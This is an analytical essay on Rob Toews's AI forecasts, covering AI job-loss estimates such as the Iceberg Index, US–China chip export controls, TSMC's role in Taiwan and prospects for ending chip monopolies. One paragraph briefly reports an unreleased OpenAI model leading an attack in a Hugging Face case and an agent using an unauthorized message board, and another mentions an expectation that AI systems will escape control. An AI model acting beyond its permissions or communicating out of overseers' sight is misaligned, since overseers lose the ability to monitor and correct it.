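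In mid-2026, Toews said in an interview for *Predicting AI*, a podcast episode from the private equity firm Hg, that policy and public opinion are easier to predict than technology because technical ability sometimes jumps without warning. The midterms only partly support this view. It was fairly easy to predict that many Americans would resent AI, but much harder to predict that they would direct their resentment at buildings. When he grades his midterm forecast, he could cite the local votes to argue that AI was "one of the central issues", but he could not argue that it dominated the election.

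### What the 11.7 percent measures

To show that job losses were only beginning, Toews cited a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. He wrote that, according to the study, AI could already replace 11.7 percent of American workers, who together earn more than $1 trillion. The 11.7 percent figure appears in the study, but it is not a share of workers.

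Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, divided 923 occupations into skills and compared them with what more than 13,000 AI tools can do. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks. After weighting the skills by importance and by how common they are, they calculated that skills AI can perform account for 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

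The index measures the share of work, by value, that AI can do, which is different from the share of jobs it can replace. Suppose a hundred people earn the same salary. If AI can do 12 percent of each person's work by value, the index is 12 percent, but AI can't fully replace anybody. Employers might then cut a few jobs, or they might let everyone do more. The index is also 12 percent if AI can do all the work of twelve people and none of the work of the other 88. Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index*, a list of questions and answers about the study, warns that a score of 12 percent is "not 12% of jobs" and that the index does not estimate job losses.

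Fortune (2025) presented the figure in much the same way as Toews, though it also noted that the index is not designed to forecast layoffs. The 11.7 percent figure probably understates what AI can do now, since it reflects the tools of 2025 and leaves out robots. But even a higher figure would not predict how many people employers will dismiss.

The evidence on employment is mixed. Chopra and colleagues cite payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. This supports Toews's point about graduates, although some of the gap may reflect growth in the comparison group rather than lost jobs. Fortune's article also mentions research from MIT's business school that found no broad net job losses from exposure to AI between 2010 and 2023, and often faster hiring at companies that adopted it. Almost all of that period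 came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about what is happening now. Both findings could be true if companies hire fewer beginners while their total staff holds steady or grows.

Toews's claim that companies laid off tens of thousands of people in 2025 "as a direct result of AI" is hard to check. An employer that cuts staff may be using AI, correcting for earlier overhiring and facing weak sales all at once, and it may prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason. Mamo said after the midterms that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss, which would make rules about AI layoffs hard to enforce. Even so, young union members in Michigan told Mamo they worried about the careers they were just starting, and Persily heard the same from programmers at Stanford.

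### Predicting a reaction

In 2024, Toews had first forecast a political fight over jobs, with a longer deadline. He wrote that by 2030, job losses from AI would be among the most widely discussed political and social issues, and people's opinions on how to handle AI would increasingly determine their party and social identity. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would go from a fringe theory to "adopted legislation".

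The first part is plausible and may already be coming true. Voters had not sorted by party by the 2026 elections, at least on data centers, where voters of both parties wanted much the same thing. In the excerpts Radical published, Toews did not specify a country or an amount for his basic income forecast, so either a small payment in one American state or a national program that people could live on might satisfy it. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, doubted in November 2026 that the proposed payments would be large enough.

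Toews does not say whether he wants a basic income. He calls it a creative proposal and adds that there will be no easy solutions or clear-cut ethical choices. Similarly, he expects politicians to defend workers but doesn't say what they should do for them. He also expects AI systems to escape control but doesn't propose a rule that might prevent it. In the Hg interview, he said AI would inevitably become a major regulatory question and advised people building companies to pay attention.

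Others have been more specific. At the same post-election event as Mamo, Penniman called for product liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Persily thought existing liability law could handle some particular harms but not a threat to human survival, and suggested pre-release testing and mandatory or voluntary incident reporting as further safeguards.

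OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack in the Hugging Face case, so an agency that examined models only before their release would have had no reason to look at it. A duty to report incidents could have applied as early as May, when OpenAI staff first saw an agent using an unauthorized message board. It is unclear from Straub's account whether the agency Toews proposed in 2020 would have had any power over models that a company does not release.

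## Chips, Taiwan and export controls to China

Advanced AI depends on specialized chips that very few companies can make, so a government that controls who gets the chips can influence who develops the technology. Toews has predicted trouble between the United States and China over AI since December 2021, when he forecast a near-total end to collaboration and investment between the two. In the excerpt that Radical Ventures published, he also wrote that tensions would get "much worse" in 2022.

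Tensions did get worse. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced export controls that stopped companies such as Nvidia from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries. But collaboration and investment continued. Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could legally sell in China, and in August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which suggests that Americans were still investing. In mid-2026 Toews told Hg that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, all came from China, and that many of Radical's companies were deciding whether to build products on them.

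### One company in Taiwan

In May 2023 Toews wrote *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, a column that a foreign policy journal later republished. Toews (2023) explained that Nvidia, Google and AMD design AI chips but all rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC's main plants are on the west coast of Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory. Toews argued that if a war shut the plants, progress in AI would suffer everywhere. He made the same case in *AI's Single Point of Failure*, a talk at a TED conference in San Francisco later that year.

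Toews opened both the column and the talk by saying that "a single facility" produces nearly all of this technology. That is an exaggeration, since TSMC has several advanced plants, but they are close enough together that a war could halt production at all of them.

He also explained why nobody could quickly replace TSMC. One of its plants cost $20 billion, and TSMC can afford this because it spreads the cost over far more chips than any competitor sells. GlobalFoundries, an American rival backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, spent billions trying to keep up and stopped pursuing the most advanced chips in 2018. Samsung could also make advanced chips, but when it began producing its latest generation in 2022, only 10 to 20 percent worked, compared with perhaps 80 percent at TSMC. Intel had fallen so far behind that it was paying TSMC to do some of its manufacturing.

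China could not simply capture the plants and run them either, because they need a constant supply of foreign materials, equipment and expertise. Toews expected that in a war, AI companies would fall back on the chips they already had, older and less efficient chips, and existing models. Prices would jump, which would hurt startups more than Google or OpenAI.

Some people think this dependence gives Taiwan a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not invade because its own economy needs TSMC's chips, and that other countries will defend Taiwan because they need the chips too. Toews was cautious about this, pointing out that the Chinese Communist Party has wanted to absorb Taiwan since 1949 for reasons unrelated to chips. He reported that many policymakers in Washington expected an invasion by 2027 or even 2025. There was no invasion by 2025, though Toews had not given either date as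 his own forecast.

The shield also complicates the obvious remedy of building plants elsewhere. Under pressure from American officials, and with generous subsidies, TSMC had agreed to spend $40 billion on two plants in Arizona. Toews called this "a big deal" but calculated that the plants would provide less than 5 percent of TSMC's output, with chips a generation behind its best. He also understood why many people in Taiwan objected, since the world has less reason to defend Taiwan if it can get its chips from Arizona.

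Biden's export controls may also weaken the shield, which Toews does not consider in his column. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that China loses less from a war that destroys TSMC's plants if it cannot buy the company's best chips anyway. The effect is probably small so far, because the controls cover only certain chips. By Toews's figures, TSMC made 70 percent of all the chips in China.

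In both the column and the talk, Toews asks what "we" can do about the danger. In the column, he answers with the hope that "cooler heads prevail". He plainly approves of making more chips in America, and in 2024 he wrote that "America needs Intel" because it is almost the only chip company with its own factories. That is the closest he comes to a recommendation on Taiwan, and he used it to support a forecast that Intel's value would rise by 2030. He didn't say what the government should do for Intel. In August 2025 the Trump administration bought about a tenth of the company.

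Toews predicted that 2023 would bring huge new commitments to American chip factories. In *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?*, Toews (2023) marked this wrong because the big commitments, including up to $100 billion from the memory-chip company Micron, had come the year before. He could have cited construction already under way to claim a success.

### How the controls might backfire

When the controls were new, Toews wrote in the 2023 column that the ban would "likely be devastating to China's AI industry", since Nvidia had made 95 percent of the AI chips in use there. The administration had also cut off China's access to the software for designing chips, the machines for making them and parts for those machines. Toews did not discuss then how China might respond.

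By December 2025, Toews still called the export controls "bold and decisive", but his main concern was that they looked likely to "backfire spectacularly". He argued that Chinese leaders had learned from losing access to the best chips that they could not rely on foreigners for such an important technology, and so had set out to build their own chip industry. He predicted that this industry would one day end Nvidia's global dominance.

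Toews expected Chinese chipmakers to make "concrete, meaningful progress toward closing the gap" in 2026, but not to come close to Nvidia's best chips. So a large gap in 2026 is not evidence against him, and his claim about Nvidia's eventual decline may take a decade or more to test.

Few people dispute that the controls have hurt. ICLE quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It also cites an estimate by Gregory Allen of CSIS that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was processing tens of thousands of advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

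It is less clear that the controls made China seek self-sufficiency. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its industrial plan in 2015, before the first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and before Biden's controls. According to ICLE, SMIC was selling chips of the advanced "7-nanometer" generation by July 2022 at the latest, three months before Biden's controls. This is weaker evidence, because China had already had a warning from the Huawei cutoff.

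Toews could make a stronger argument by focusing on customers. Before the controls, Chinese companies overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's chips, whatever their government wanted. A subsidized chipmaker with few customers has little money to reinvest and few users to find its mistakes. The United States gave Huawei customers it could not have won by itself when it banned Nvidia's best products. The controls probably sped up an effort that China had already begun, though Toews's phrase "wakeup call" gives them too much credit for starting it. He does not estimate how much they sped it up, which is the important question.

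His prediction that China will eventually catch up is hard to reconcile with his 2023 column. China faces the same costs that defeated GlobalFoundries, and it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Unlike GlobalFoundries, however, the Chinese state can accept losses for as long as it thinks national security requires.

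### The case that the controls are working

Chris McGuire worked on technology policy toward China in Biden's White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He compared Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chips in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from the autumn of 2025. Huawei's best chip was then roughly equal on paper to one Nvidia had released three years earlier, and Nvidia's newest was about four times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's published plans showed no improvement on its best chip until the end of 2027. By then, according to both companies' plans, Nvidia's best would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

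Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Commerce Department put its output for 2025 at 200,000, while Nvidia was making about 5 million. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026. McGuire expected Nvidia to make 7 or 8 million in 2027, and if each were 26 times as powerful as a Huawei chip, Huawei would need about 200 million to match them. Even on generous assumptions about how many of the chips worked, that would take 11 million wafers a year, when TSMC made 17 million for all its customers.

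McGuire does not think China can get around this by linking many weak chips together. He assumes that Huawei can link them with no loss of performance, but says it cannot make enough of them. He also rejects the comparison with solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese companies overtook foreign ones. Chipmaking requires the most complicated machines in the world, and China can't buy the best of them. Huawei's history supports him. In 2019 it designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, and the new chip was worse relative to its competitors than the 2019 one had been.

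McGuire's numbers for 2026 and 2027 are projections, and for simplicity he assumed that each company makes only its best chip. He also helped run the policy he is defending. But he points out that Nvidia has a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, because the Trump administration had begun to permit sales of chips only slightly better than China's own.

McGuire's case weakens Toews's forecast for 2026 more than it weakens his long-term argument. Toews had already conceded that China would remain far behind, but he predicted progress toward "closing the gap". On McGuire's figures, Chinese output can double in a year while the gap widens, because Nvidia is improving faster. When Toews grades this forecast, he could count more and better Chinese chips as success, though a stricter reading would require China to gain on Nvidia.

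### The controls in 2026

American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 Trump blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, and in July he allowed it again. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, McGuire called the policy "incoherent". He thought no H200s had reached China yet but expected some would, and said they might add as much computing power as China could produce in a year. Another CFR forecast put the possible gain at two to three years' worth.

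The controls also have large gaps. Smugglers get chips into China, and McGuire acknowledged that a Chinese company can legally train its models on American cloud services. Biden introduced some restrictions on this shortly before leaving office, but Trump removed them without replacing them. Trump had also not updated the rules on chipmaking equipment, which McGuire considers the foundation of the policy.

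His host on the podcast, Sebastian Mallaby, had supported the controls in 2022 but now had doubts. If Chinese models are only three to six months behind, he argued, how fast each country puts AI to use may matter more. China could be this close in models while far behind in chips partly because a company can train a good model with relatively few chips but needs a great many to run it for millions of users. The controls may therefore limit how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, still attributed China's constraints largely to the controls, and described a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the best.

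There are also signs of the progress Toews expected. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that China was mass-producing its own deep ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC used this older technology to make its 7-nanometer chips, printing each layer in several passes. If the Chinese machines are precise enough for that work, SMIC could expand without foreign suppliers. The Chinese machines would not replace EUV machines, and some deep ultraviolet machines can print only much coarser patterns.

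ICLE argues that whether the controls prove wise depends heavily on timing. Suppose they hold China back until 2032 but lead it to become self-sufficient in chips then, instead of in 2040. If AI gives its owners a decisive economic or military advantage before 2032, the controls will have been wise. If that happens between 2032 and 2040, the United States will have lost its leverage just before needing it. If it happens after 2040, China would have had its own chips either way.

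This may explain why Toews worries more about the long term than McGuire does. In the same list of predictions, Toews wrote that superintelligence was probably not close. But by June 2026 the US government considered two of Anthropic's models dangerous enough to put under export controls. This suggests that AI with serious security uses is arriving while China is still short of chips, which supports McGuire's view, at least for now.

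A person who accepts the backfire argument still has to choose a policy. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom ICLE quotes, would sell China finished chips but tighten the ban on the machines that make them. Huawei would lose its captive customers and still lack the best equipment. But Chinese AI companies would immediately get the computing power that Biden wanted to deny them. The change might also come too late, because Chinese leaders who have seen Washington ban a chip in April and allow it in July have good reason to keep building their own chips. Toews's published excerpts don't say which policy he would choose.

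### An end to two monopolies

In 2026 Toews predicted that by 2030 TSMC would lose its monopoly on making the most advanced chips and ASML its monopoly on EUV machines. Three years earlier he had called TSMC's position "unassailable". He now argued that demand for AI chips had become "essentially infinite" while these two companies' capacity limited supply, so anyone who found another way to make chips would earn a fortune.

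The incentive is real, but 2030 is very soon. Between Toews's column and his talk, the planned start of TSMC's first Arizona plant slipped from 2024 to 2025, even though the company was only repeating what it already did in Taiwan. A newcomer would have to invent a process, prove that it works and then build factories.

Toews cited Xerox, IBM and AT&T as precedents, which he said had proved vulnerable to agile upstarts and new technology. He did not mention the government's role. A court settlement with the Justice Department broke up AT&T in 1984, the FTC made Xerox license its patents to competitors in 1975, and IBM began selling its software separately from its computers while facing an antitrust case. These examples support antitrust enforcement at least as well as they support betting on startups. But antitrust enforcement would be hard to apply to TSMC and ASML because they are foreign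 companies that the United States relies on.

Toews also has money at stake. He told Hg that Radical was increasingly looking at and investing in hardware companies, and named chips and lithography among the fields where he saw rapid innovation.

The end of these monopolies would also affect the export controls. The United States can deny China chipmaking equipment because, by McGuire's count, five companies in America and allied countries make most of the advanced machines. Washington would keep that power if an American startup broke ASML's monopoly, and the world might depend less on Taiwan, but the controls would lose most of their force if a Chinese company broke it. Toews doesn't say in the published excerpt who the challengers will be, so his forecast would come true in either case.
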